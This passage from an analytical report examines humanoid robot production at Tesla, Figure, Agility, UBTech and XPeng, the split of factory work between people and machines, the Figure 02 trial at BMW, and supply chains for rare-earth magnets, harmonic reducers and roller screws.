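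Musk also wants to be sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. A short working life limits the size of a fleet however fast the factory runs, because new robots end up replacing worn-out ones. A plant making 1,000 robots a week could keep at most about 4,300 in service if each lasted a month, but 260,000 if each lasted five years, as Agility assumes for Digit.

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, which makes reliable production harder. 易 reports Musk's view that the weakest link in the supply chain will set the pace of production. With that many parts, a defect rate of one in 10,000 (an invented figure) would leave only 37% of robots with no faulty part. The rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for 90% of robots to have none. Like Figure, Tesla can't rely on proven components. Musk told investors on the second-quarter call that "everything on the robot is new", according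 to AllMind's transcript.

The software isn't ready either. Tesla's cars collect driving data from their owners' journeys, but Tesla has no comparable fleet of robots. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". If Tesla kept to the August pace of 300 robots a week, it would build 18,600 in the roughly 62 weeks between the October call and the end of 2027, nearly enough to fill the academy at its largest. The wait for customers therefore needn't leave the line idle. But Tesla, like Figure, will be the main user of its own robots for another year, so its output won't be evidence of demand.

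Tesla has reasons to avoid building many more than that. It doesn't intend to sell the version it is making now, and it plans to change the robot's main chip around April 2027. Every robot built before then will be outdated, and Agility's write-down on early Digits shows how costly outdated robots can be.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk again discussed the schedule. He expected "a very useful robot" to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and thought robots could reach homes in about a year, but he did not say Tesla would make a million in 2027. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) gives the fullest account. In *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, 刘 (2026) reports that deliveries outside Tesla would start around the end of 2027, the same timing given in October. Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk again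 gave no number of robots.

Without a number, "at scale" could mean 2,000 a week or 20,000. Going from about 400 a week in August 2026 to 20,000 by late 2027 would take a fiftyfold increase in 15 months, with output doubling every eleven or twelve weeks. Tesla's output grew faster than that between spring and August, but from a very low base, where adding a few workstations makes a large difference. Its suppliers would also have to grow to support 20,000 a week, or about a million robots a year. A million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, a compact type of gear, about six times what the world now makes, according to 克雷西 (2026) in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*.

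Electrek noted that Tesla's Cybertruck took more than a year to get from first production to meaningful volume, even though Tesla had long experience with cars. A similar delay would put meaningful Optimus volume in late 2027 or later, so Musk's date is plausible if "at scale" means several thousand robots a week. Reaching 20,000 a week by then looks very unlikely.

The Texas plant is much further off. Tesla plans to build its next model, Optimus 4, there, with a target of ten million a year, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That is more than five robots for each car Tesla makes now, based on its third-quarter rate of about 1.9 million cars a year. Tesla has started construction but has given no date for reaching the target, and without one the figure is no more useful for forecasting than Agility's undated scenarios.

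Even these targets fall short of some of Musk's forecasts. In October EconoTimes reported that he predicted 100 million humanoids by 2031. If Fremont and Texas both ran at their full targets from the start of 2028, they would build 44 million by the end of 2031. Other companies, or further Tesla plants, would have to make the remaining 56 million.

### UBTech's 10,000 a year and its 16,123 humanoids

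UBTech started production at Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. At one robot every ten minutes, the plant needs only one shift a day to reach its stated capacity, so a second shift would nearly double output if UBTech had enough parts and orders. It is less clear whether UBTech can sell that many robots.

Gasgoo reports that UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. The Liuzhou line could build that many in about 154 hours, or a little over 19 shifts. At the same rate of sales, UBTech would sell 1,842 in a year, or 18% of the plant's capacity. UBTech sold these robots before the plant opened and must have built them elsewhere, but the sales give a fair idea of demand just before the expansion.

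UBTech's total for the same six months was 16,123 humanoids, but 15,202 of them were smaller, much cheaper robots. Liuzhou mainly makes the industrial Walker S and Cruzr series, so the total does not show that a plant making 10,000 a year is far too small for its orders. Full-size robots brought in 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan ($90,000) each. Everything else UBTech sold brought in 680 million yuan. Even if all of that came from the smaller humanoids, they would have averaged less than 45,000 yuan ($6,300), a fourteenth of the price of a full-size one.

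Sales of small humanoids are weak evidence that a company can build or sell 10,000 industrial ones. A small robot's joints carry much less weight, and a $6,000 robot is unlikely to have the kind of hand that is holding Tesla back. Small humanoids can still be good products, and a company learns about motors, wiring, testing and repairs by making thousands of them.

The growth in full-size sales is better evidence. UBTech's 921 sales were more than 20 times its total for the first half of 2025, which works out at 45 robots. Revenue from them rose about fifteenfold, so the average price fell by roughly a quarter. To run its Liuzhou factory at full capacity, UBTech needs to sell 5,000 every six months, 5.4 times as many as it sold in the latest half. That is a large increase to expect for a robot that, by UBTech's own account in January, was at most half as efficient as a person. But it is far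 smaller than the increase Tesla needs, and smaller than the one UBTech achieved over the past year.

### XPeng and the competition to be first

XPeng has started automated production of its humanoid, IRON, according to Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (13 October 2026). Less than a month earlier, TechRadar's *China's UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* described the Liuzhou factory as a world first, and Agility had claimed the first humanoid factory for RoboFab in 2023. Each claim depends on an adjective such as "automated" or "smart", which doesn't show how many robots the factory makes. An automated line can still be slow or stand idle, so judging XPeng's would require dated counts of finished robots, like those Figure gave for BotQ.

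Musk has said that no competitor is close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks that XPeng and Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker owned by Hyundai, look at least as far along. They may well be in robot design, but the evidence that Tesla leads in production volume is stronger than the evidence that it leads in hands or software.

### What separates large sales from large targets

Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, counted 36,000 humanoids sold worldwide in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The total includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000 were full-size robots with AI control, the kind that Figure, Tesla and the Liuzhou plant are trying to make in volume. Most companies that have shipped thousands of humanoids probably did so by selling simpler machines that already have buyers.

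BotQ, RoboFab and Liuzhou together have a stated capacity of about 32,000 full-size robots a year, while worldwide sales were about 12,000 a year at the first-half rate. Fremont, at its target, would make 83 times as many robots as were being sold worldwide. The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla and Figure, because robots they keep for themselves aren't counted as sales. The 6,000 robots sold worldwide in the first half average about 230 a week, fewer than the several hundred that Tesla built in a week in August.

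UBTech's target for Liuzhou is roughly five times its current sales. Tesla instead started with a volume at which custom parts and dedicated machines would make a humanoid cheap, then began designing a robot and a production line to match. Agility's case for building ahead of demand also applies to Tesla, which can better afford to try it. Tesla expected to invest about $20 billion across its whole business in 2026, and it has more experience of mass production than Figure or Agility.

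Tesla has installed most of a production line for a robot whose hands, gears and chip are still changing, so it may have to replace much of that equipment before it sells a robot. It has yet to report any revenue from Optimus. UBTech risks less money per plant and has paying customers, but its robots must become considerably more useful before those customers will want five times as many. On present evidence, UBTech's target is more believable than Tesla's, though Tesla could miss its target by 95% and still make more full-size humanoids than UBTech hopes to.

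A dash in the table marks a missing figure, not zero. The last column gives the date of the output figure, or the date of the status if there is no output figure.

| Plant | Stated capacity or target, robots a year | Status | Latest known output | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, BotQ | 12,000 (first line) | In production | 1,000 Figure 03 robots in total; recent pace about 2,800 a year | July 2026 |
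| Agility, RoboFab | 10,000 (peak) | Low-volume production; changing to Digit 5 | Roughly 40 to 75 robots in the year (estimate) | 2025 |
| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million (target; no capacity in Tesla's report) | Early ramp | Several hundred a week (press report) | August 2026 |
| Tesla, Texas | 10 million (target) | Under construction | None | December 2026 |
| UBTech, Liuzhou | Just over 10,000 | In production since 12 September 2026 | – (company sold 921 full-size robots in the half-year before the plant opened) | June 2026 |
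| XPeng, IRON line | – | Automated production started | – | October 2026 |

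## Finding out which jobs robots do and which people do

To learn who or what builds the robots at a plant, an outsider has to break the work into jobs and find out whether people, humanoids or fixed automation do each one. Fixed automation is machinery set up for one kind of task, such as a grease dispenser, a robot arm on a bench or a driverless cart. A count of finished robots does not show this, because one plant might make 50 a week with 400 workers and another might make the same number with 40 workers and a lot of machinery.

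The list should follow a robot through the plant from the delivery of its parts to its final test. It should also include jobs away from the line, such as repairing machines, dealing with suppliers and working out why a batch of robots keeps failing, because leaving them out makes a plant look more automated than it is.

Each entry also needs a note on the evidence. A company's description of a particular machine at a particular station is fairly good evidence, because employees and visitors could contradict it. A promise shows only what the company intended. If a company promotes its automation but doesn't mention a job, people probably do that job, though this is only an inference.

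### The jobs at BotQ

Figure's announcement of March 2025 and its production report of spring 2026 give enough detail for a rough list.

| Job at BotQ | Who or what does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking deliveries | Probably people | Figure describes the criteria but no inspection machine |
| Carrying parts between stations | Unknown | Figure promised humanoids for 2025 but did not mention them in 2026 |
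| Greasing gearboxes | Fixed automation | Figure describes the dispenser |
| Picking up, scanning and testing battery cells | Fixed automation | Figure describes the station |
| Assembling actuators, hands and battery packs | Probably people for most steps | Figure names few automated steps |
| Final assembly | Probably people | Figure names no machine or humanoid |
| Functional tests and burn-in | Test software, while the new robot does the exercises | Figure describes the tests |
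| Rework | Probably people | Up to one robot in five fails its first test, and Figure names no repair machine |
| Planning the line and managing suppliers | People | Figure describes the teams |

Figure gave the grease dispenser and the cell station as examples, so BotQ may well have other machines, especially after spending a year raising production. Both jobs suit fixed automation because the grease always goes in the same places and the battery cells are identical.

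A humanoid would be a poor choice for either job. A stationary machine will nearly always beat a walking robot at a short motion that never changes, and it will usually cost less. That leaves humanoids to compete for jobs where the parts, positions or movements vary, and those are much harder to automate.

Figure's fairly modest plan was for a "hybrid workforce" in which humanoids would take over repetitive tasks under human oversight, and it expected to use more of them over time. But Figure left that work out of its 2026 list of uses for its robots, and press coverage since then has focused on how many robots it has built. Humanoids may be carrying parts at BotQ without publicity, but if they were doing assembly, Figure would probably have shown it.

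### Carrying parts at RoboFab and Liuzhou

Agility Robotics planned only to have Digits move totes at RoboFab, alongside more than 500 human workers. OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, overstated the robots' role when it wrote that the plant would "rely on Digit robots to build robots". Neither the plan nor the report is evidence that Digits have since done the work.

In February 2025, Apptronik and Jabil, a contract manufacturer, announced a plan for Jabil to make Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. Jabil would also test the new robots in its own factories on sorting, delivering parts to the line and simple assembly. The two companies hoped that Apollo robots would eventually help build more Apollos.

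At Liuzhou, humanoids carry things alongside the human operators Gasgoo mentions. According to 曹, the equipment for final assembly includes collaborative arms and power-assisted manipulators. A collaborative arm limits its own force so that people can work next to it without a fence. A power-assisted manipulator takes the weight of a heavy part while a worker steers it by hand, so a plant without assembly workers would have little use for one. UBTech's announcement gives no headcount, but this equipment makes it very likely that people do much of the final assembly and arms do some steps.

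UBTech has gone further in automating the work around assembly. Software schedules orders and the delivery of materials. An automatic store holds 112 finished robots, nearly 19 hours of production at the plant's design speed, on 65 square metres of floor. Clerks and warehouse workers would otherwise do these jobs, so the automation reduces human labour without needing humanoids.

### What "80% automated" can mean

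XPeng makes the boldest claim about assembly. At a launch event in September 2026, its humanoid IRON walked off a new production line after automated final assembly. XPeng said it had automated more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

The automation rate depends on which steps the company counts as core processes. In a hypothetical example, a robot takes 100 steps to assemble, and the company counts 40 of them as core. If machines do 33 of those 40 steps and none of the others, the rate is above 80%, but people still do 67 of the 100 steps. Steps also take different amounts of time. A machine may drive a screw in a few seconds, while a worker may need many minutes to route a bundle of cables through an arm. A plant could therefore automate most of its steps and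 still need people for most of the assembly time.

The design of IRON suggests which hours those might be. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) reports that the robot has 76 degrees of freedom, or independent ways it can move, including 21 in each hand. More than half of its possible movements are therefore in its hands, where the parts are smallest and most crowded. If XPeng buys the hands, assembles them elsewhere or leaves them out of its core processes, the 80% covers much less of the work than it seems to.

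XPeng has not yet tested its claim at volume. Mass production was due by the end of 2026, but Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that it will begin in January 2027. XPeng plans to have the first IRONs greet customers, present cars, guide visitors, inspect sites and handle small items at its own stores and industrial parks, rather than build more IRONs.

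Descriptions of other plants are even harder to interpret. *China's first automated humanoid robot line, with 10,000-unit annual capacity, starts production* describes a line in Foshan on which all 24 assembly processes are "fully digitalized". That could mean that machines do the work, or equally that a screen shows a worker the next step and an electronic screwdriver records the torque. EngineAI, another Chinese humanoid maker, is more specific. Australian Manufacturing's *New factory in China opens for humanoid robot mass production* says that EngineAI's plant has automated locking (probably the fastening of screws), gluing and laser welding. This claim is easier to check because it names the operations, and all three are classic jobs for fixed automation.

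In Munich, Agile Robots makes industrial arms and a humanoid called Agile ONE. Its robots assemble other robots, but people still make the hands and do the final assembly, according to *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026). Agile Robots has supplied more than 20,000 automation systems to factories, and with that experience it presumably would have automated those jobs if it could have done so cheaply. This suggests that a humanoid's hands will be among the last parts that robots learn to assemble.

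### FANUC's robots that build robots

FANUC, the Japanese maker of industrial arms, has had robots on its assembly lines for more than four decades. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) described a new factory where many robots assembled motors. By 2021 the company had more than 4,000 robots in its own factories. In *Leading by example* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2021), Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC's European business, said that robots at one of those factories were assembling new robots, and that some plants ran with only a handful of people.

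FANUC also makes robots in volume. It produced about 8,000 industrial robots a month during the recovery from the pandemic, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That rate is about 96,000 a year, more than 30 times BotQ's pace in mid-2026.

FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, a tour of the company's plants, shows that they are unevenly automated. Robots do every step of making servo amplifiers, the electronic units that drive motors. They mount the circuit boards, cooling fins and fans in the enclosures and then test the assembled units. The machining shops can run unattended through nights and weekends. But people and collaborative robots work together on the heavy parts of injection-moulding machines and on the spindles of machine tools. FANUC describes automatic transport and testing in its robot factory but does not say how much of the assembly is automatic.

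FANUC has several advantages that a humanoid maker lacks. An industrial arm typically has about six joints, whereas Figure 03 has around 30 actuators. The arm also usually carries a simple gripper instead of a hand with many small joints. FANUC can keep a design in production for years, long enough to recover the cost of a special fixture or feeder. Figure, by contrast, had designed its next robot within months of building the thousandth Figure 03. FANUC's example shows that robots can build robots when engineers adapt the product and the factory to suit them, but it is little evidence that a humanoid can take over the work in an ordinary workshop.

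People also still work in FANUC's factories, but their jobs have changed. Tanzawa said most of them are engineers who work behind the scenes and get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong.

### The Figure 02 trial at BMW

The best-measured factory job for a humanoid so far was loading sheet metal in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which Figure 02 robots did in 2025. A worker normally takes the parts from a rack or bin and places them on a fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Industrial arms then weld them together. The humanoid took over the worker's task and had to place the parts to within five millimetres in about two seconds.

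Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, more than 90,000 parts and more than 30,000 cars over an 11-month deployment. Each load consisted of three parts, so the totals are consistent with one load per car.

Figure said that the robot ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would come to about 2,400 hours in 11 months. It also mentioned "six months of daily runtime", which would come to 1,300 hours on the same schedule. The 11 months therefore probably include several months of testing before regular work began. BMW says the robot supported production for ten months.

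Figure set three targets for the robot. It had to complete a loading cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for the loading itself. It had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. It also had to get through each shift without a person pausing or resetting it. Figure published the targets but not the results.

Dividing 1,250 hours by 30,000 loads gives an average of 150 seconds per load, against a target of 84. At the target pace, the robot would have needed only 700 hours. It wasn't necessarily slow, since it may have spent much of the time waiting for the welding arms or standing by while the line was stopped. But a person who kept to the 84-second cycle could have loaded the same parts in about 18 forty-hour weeks, which limits how much human work the robot can have replaced.

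The other two targets are harder to meet together than they look separately. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. Even a 99% success rate would leave about four faulty loads per shift, and the robot would have to notice and correct all of them itself to finish without help. The most important number missing from the results is the number of interventions, which would show how close Figure came to this.

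In the trial, the hardware failed most often in the forearm. Figure had packed three degrees of freedom, a circuit board and cables into a small space that was hard to cool. The board passed signals between the main computer and the wrist, and the cables flexed as the wrist moved. In Figure 03, each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the main computer, so Figure could remove the board and the moving cables. The change probably made the robot easier to build and more reliable.

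### The dispute over the BMW trial

Early descriptions of the trial made it sound much larger than it was. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of the company's robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune that only one robot worked at a time, and that until some point in March it had only practised outside production hours. The robot then began doing the same limited job during live production. Figure did not reply to the magazine's questions.

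Later evidence supports BMW on the size of the trial. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that it involved two robots, and the published totals cover a single task. But the trial also became more substantial than sceptics might have expected that spring, since loading parts for 30,000 cars is real production work. The phrase "contributed to the production of 30,000 cars" is accurate, but it could mislead readers who don't know that the contribution was loading three pieces of sheet metal per car.

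In June 2026 BMW announced a second project, this time with Figure 03, in one of the plant's assembly and logistics halls. Torka describes the job in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot sorts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automatic train or cart then takes them to the line, where people fit them to the cars.

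BMW is also testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, in Leipzig. The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026) says that BMW planned a pilot there for summer 2026 and wanted to explore using the robot to make batteries and components, which might bring humanoids closer to assembly work.

Figure and BMW have not published totals for the second Spartanburg project. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, said in August that the robots were "still slower than humans" but developing quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). UBTech similarly said in January that its humanoids were at most half as efficient as people.

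Experts disagree on whether such jobs need a humanoid. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* argues that fixed automation can't do the sorting job, because the robot has to handle parts, step sideways and pull a heavy cart. Ben Armstrong, director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" and said that simpler machines could do many repetitive jobs for less. The carmaker GM is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs.

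Armstrong's side seems to have the better argument about building robots. Legs are useful for fetching parts from around a large hall. At BMW, Figure 02 took an estimated 1.2 million steps, or about 40 for each load of three parts. But in final assembly the work usually stays on a bench, where a pair of arms with good hands could do it, so if robots take over the assembly of humanoids, many of them may not be humanoids.

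### Why cables, connectors, small screws and faults are hard

Sheet metal is fairly easy for a robot to handle because it keeps its shape. Once the robot has found one edge, it can work out where the rest of the part is. A cable changes shape whenever something touches it, so the robot has to keep track of its whole length, even when its own hand or the housing hides part of it. The robot must also leave enough slack for the joint to turn, but not so much that the joint pinches the cable. If the slack is wrong, the robot being built may work perfectly until the joint has moved a few thousand times, which is one reason for a long burn-in.

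Connectors need more precision. A small plug may have to line up with its socket to within a few tenths of a millimetre, compared with five millimetres for the parts at BMW. People do the last part by touch, wiggling the plug until they feel it slide in and then pushing until it clicks. A robot with weak touch sensing may stop with the plug only halfway in, and the plug can then pass an electrical test but shake loose later.

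Small screws are difficult for a humanoid hand but fairly easy for a dedicated machine. The hand has to pick up the screw, hold it straight and start turning it without pushing too hard, because a screw that goes in at a slight angle damages the thread. An automatic screwdriver avoids most of this by feeding each screw into the tool in the right position, as UBTech's tightening system does at Liuzhou. Screws are still difficult in cramped places, such as the inside of a forearm, where the tool doesn't fit or the worker has to hold a cable aside at the same time.

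Fault-finding is hard because one symptom can have several causes. If a new robot's arm trembles during a test, the cause could be a bad sensor, a loose plug, a worn gear or a wrong software setting. Software may soon do much of this work. Figure says its diagnostics can find the root cause of a failure in its fleet within minutes. Repairs will probably take longer to automate, because they involve opening a finished robot, moving the cables out of the way and undoing the assembly in an order that depends on the fault.

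### The case for learned control

A traditional industrial robot follows a programmed path, so every part has to be where the programmer expected it. A learned controller is a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands many times a second. If a part slips, the next images show its new position and the commands adjust. Figure argues that sorting parts at BMW requires this kind of control, because bins, carts and parts are never in quite the same place twice. Cables are a more extreme version of the same problem, because they move whenever the robot touches them. With more training and better touch sensing, learned control might therefore handle cables too.

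Figure's work on walking gives this argument some support. Its engineers trained a controller in simulation on thousands of randomly varied terrains, and a robot using the same network then climbed real stairs without further training. If simulation could teach robots to use their hands as well, they could practise for the equivalent of years without wearing out hardware or needing a person to demonstrate.

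Stairs are easier to simulate than wiring, though. They are rigid, and a simulator only has to get the contact between foot and step roughly right. It would have to model a cable bending, a screw thread catching and a plug clicking into place much more precisely. Learning to assemble will probably require a lot of data from real robots, which a large fleet like Figure's can help collect. But learning can't make up for hardware too weak to survive the work, and both Figure 02's forearm and Tesla's Optimus hand have caused trouble.

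Engineers can also redesign the robot being built so that an assembly robot needs less skill to put it together. Figure, for example, removed the moving cables from the wrist and merged parts so that there were fewer to join. Factories may well combine the two approaches, using designs that are easier to assemble and controllers that can handle the difficult steps that remain.

Robots will probably master most of this work eventually, because human assemblers do it with ordinary eyes and fingers and a few weeks of training. Predicting when is much harder. Companies have published factory results for humanoids mostly on loading, carrying and sorting. A success rate for humanoids fitting connectors over several months on a production line would be far stronger evidence than another video.

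### The work that would remain

Even a plant with robots at every bench would need people for some time. Designers develop the next model and correct faults in the current one. At BotQ, manufacturing engineers divide the assembly into stations, choose the tools, design the fixtures and work out how to test parts on the line. They also ask the designers to change parts that take too long to fit. At least part of this work has to be repeated for each new model.

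Figure also hired a team to find and manage suppliers, and it has had to qualify hundreds. A supplier that changes a material or wears out a mould can cause faults that appear only weeks later. A separate reliability team tests parts until they fail, using ovens and actuator testers, and works out why. Technicians repair robots that fail their tests and service those that have left the plant.

Replacing assembly workers with robots would also create some jobs. Some people would produce training data by demonstrating tasks or steering robots through them. Others would watch the robots and step in when one got stuck. At first, one person might supervise two or three robots. If each robot worked at half a person's pace, this would save little or no labour, because two robots would replace only one worker. If one person could supervise 20 robots, that person and the robots would replace ten workers.

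At that last ratio, the plant would need about a tenth of its former assembly staff, plus the engineers, supplier managers and repair technicians.

### 100 hours of plant labour per robot

RoboFab's staffing plan implies 100 hours of labour per robot, counting only work at the plant (500 people working 2,000 hours each to build 10,000 robots). The plan assumes the plant is running at full capacity, so the figure indicates what Agility thought achievable and is not a measurement.

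BotQ provides a rough check. It has more than 150 networked workstations and has demonstrated a cycle time of one hour. If one person worked at each station, each robot would take about 150 hours of labor. The true figure could be lower, because some stations may run by themselves, or higher, because people who move parts or repair machines may not have a station. Still, the estimates for the two plants are similar, which is reassuring.

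The estimate can be used to test claims of automation. If each robot takes 100 hours of labour, a plant that finishes one every ten minutes, as Liuzhou is designed to do, would need 600 people working at any moment. XPeng's line is supposed to finish one every two and a half minutes, which would take 2,400 people. If XPeng reaches that pace with only a few hundred people, and without buying finished modules from elsewhere, automation will have removed most of the labour in the plant, regardless of what XPeng counts as a core process.

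The 100 hours leave out everyone outside Salem, including most of Agility's engineers. Agility has had more than 300 employees across all its sites, who would provide about 600,000 hours of work a year. It made an estimated 40 to 75 robots in 2025, so the whole company's labour came to about 8,000 to 15,000 hours per robot. Much of that went into research, software and customer support, which would not grow in step with production, so the hours per robot would fall as output rose. Still, for a company at this stage, assembly is a tiny part of the human work behind each robot.

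RoboFab would need few humanoids to replace its workers, so the obstacle is what the robots can do. If humanoids could do every job in the plant at half a person's pace and each worked 6,000 hours a year, about 333 of them could replace all 500 workers. The plant could build that many in 12 days at its stated capacity.

The financial gain would be small too. At the $24 to $28 an hour that Sankar estimated for a warehouse worker, 100 hours of labour cost $2,400 to $2,800. Skilled assemblers would cost more, but even at $50 an hour the total would be $5,000. The parts for one Digit cost more than $125,000, so a plant without workers would save only a few per cent of the cost of a robot. Most of the remaining cost is in the parts delivered to the factory, which also take a great deal of human labour to make.

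## Tracing the parts, materials and machines that come from outside

At BotQ, Figure assembles actuators, hands, battery packs and complete robots, but it buys most of the individual parts. One of its actuators may contain a coil wound by one supplier, magnets pressed and baked by another, and bearings from a third. Those suppliers buy wire, metal powder and steel from other companies, and nearly all of them use machines that somebody else made.

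Figure can fairly be called "vertically integrated" in its design work and its last few production steps, which cover the most expensive modules. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (2026) that actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, sensors 10–20%, computing and control 10–15%, and the frame and battery 5–10% each. But before Figure assembles an actuator, other companies have mined and refined the metals, cut the gears and made the chips.

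Doing so much assembly in-house is also a sign of a young industry. McKinsey found that most humanoid makers, like Figure, still have to develop their own modules. It expects them to buy more finished modules once orders are large and steady enough for suppliers to invest. Robot plants may therefore make a smaller share of each robot as the industry grows.

A few companies also make some of their own parts. 1X, which makes the NEO humanoid, builds its own motors in Hayward, California, according to Humanoid Guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*, a summary of a Forbes article. Forbes was responding to a New York Times claim that building a humanoid without China is "nearly impossible". 1X shows that a company can do without Chinese motors, but the magnets inside the motors are much harder to replace.

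### Permanent magnets

An electric motor turns because current in its coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets. With stronger magnets, a smaller motor can deliver the same turning force, which matters in a wrist or a finger, where space is tight. The strongest magnets in common use are made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them magnetic when the motor gets hot. Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium are rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in rich deposits.

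Mining companies dig up rare-earth ore or pump a solution through clay to dissolve the metals in place. Processing plants crush and mill the ore, concentrate the useful minerals and dissolve them in acid. They then have to separate the rare earths from one another, which is difficult because the elements are chemically so similar. The usual method mixes the solution with an organic liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, and repeats this many times. If each round multiplied the ratio between two elements by 1.5, it would take about 17 rounds to go from equal amounts to 1,000 to one. Real plants need more rounds, and they have to repeat the process for each pair of elements.

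Separation produces oxides, which another plant turns into metal by passing a current through molten salt. A strip caster pours molten alloy onto a cold spinning wheel, where it freezes into flakes. Mills grind the flakes to a fine powder. A press squeezes the powder into blocks while a strong magnetic field lines up the grains. A furnace then heats the blocks until the grains fuse, a step called sintering. Other machines cut, coat and magnetise the finished pieces.

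China's share of the magnet supply chain rises at each stage. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered magnets, up from about half of the magnets in 2005, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia cut the top supplier's share of refining to 85% in 2025, according to the agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). But the magnet plants planned outside China would use only about a third of the ore expected from mines outside China by 2035, and much of the rest would probably still go to China.

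People drive and repair the mining equipment, take samples, adjust the chemistry as the ore changes, and maintain the furnaces. They also handle the waste, which is often radioactive because rare-earth ores tend to contain thorium and uranium. The IEA found that companies outside China lack practical experience of making magnets to industrial specifications, and that very few non-Chinese companies make strip casters, alignment presses and other special equipment. Some of these machines take several years to arrive, so a company with its own mine would still be far from making its own magnets.

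### China's export controls and Optimus

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply that month and the next, and some carmakers cut production or temporarily shut plants. Musk said in April that the controls had disrupted production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be put to military use (Reuters, *Musk says Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots affected by China's export curbs*, 2025). According to Fortune, he said the robot's arms need these magnets because their motors have to fit into a small space without overheating.

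China eventually granted licences, though magnets from other countries still cost considerably more. Tesla must have found enough magnets to build several hundred robots a week by August 2026, so the controls delayed Optimus without stopping it, but the dependence on China remains. In October 2025 China announced much wider rules, which would also have required a licence for parts made in other countries if they contained Chinese rare earths. Buying finished motors from Japan or Taiwan would then not have avoided the controls.

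China suspended the October rules for a year after a summit with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension never covered the April 2025 licence requirement, which still applies to dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A Chinese supplier therefore still needs permission for each export of the heat-resistant magnets that suit a robot's arm.

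The sums needed to end this dependence are modest, but money alone would not end it quickly. The IEA estimated that countries outside China could meet their own projected demand for magnet rare earths by investing about $60 billion over ten years. A stockpile covering a year of their at-risk imports would cost around $200 million to run. Engineers can also design motors that need less of these metals. Japan's demand for rare earths is 30% lower than in 2010, when earlier Chinese controls cut its supplies and its government and industry began looking for substitutes. Humanoid makers have less freedom to cut back than most manufacturers, because a motor with weaker magnets has to be larger and heavier.

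### Gears, roller screws and bearings

Many humanoid joints use a harmonic reducer, also called a strain-wave gear, to turn more slowly than their motors. It has a thin steel cup with teeth around its rim. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which presses the teeth outwards against a rigid toothed ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, the cup moves back by two teeth for every turn of the motor. The joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, apart from friction, with a hundred times its turning force. Joints that need a straight push may use a planetary roller screw instead, in which threaded rollers circle a threaded shaft and spread the load over many points of contact.

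These parts begin as very clean steel, because a speck of impurity can start a crack in metal that bends or rolls millions of times. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* lists Austria's Voestalpine, Nippon Steel and the American company Timken as typical suppliers for roller screws. A machine shop cuts the steel roughly to shape, and a furnace hardens it to resist wear. Hardening also warps the steel slightly, so a grinding machine has to give screw threads or bearing tracks their final shape. In an article on grinding machines from the German company Junker, the trade publication MTDCNC explained that poor tooth shape or surface finish causes noise and vibration in a joint. Junker has an interest in that argument, but it is standard in gear making.

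Temperature is one reason this work needs skilled people. A steel screw 20 centimetres long grows by about 12 thousandths of a millimetre when it warms by 5°C, which may be more than the thread's permitted error. Machinists set up the grinders, reshape the wheels as they wear, measure samples and find out why a batch has drifted out of tolerance. McKinsey expects harmonic reducers and roller screws to be among the worst bottlenecks, because new capacity needs special tools and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve new suppliers.

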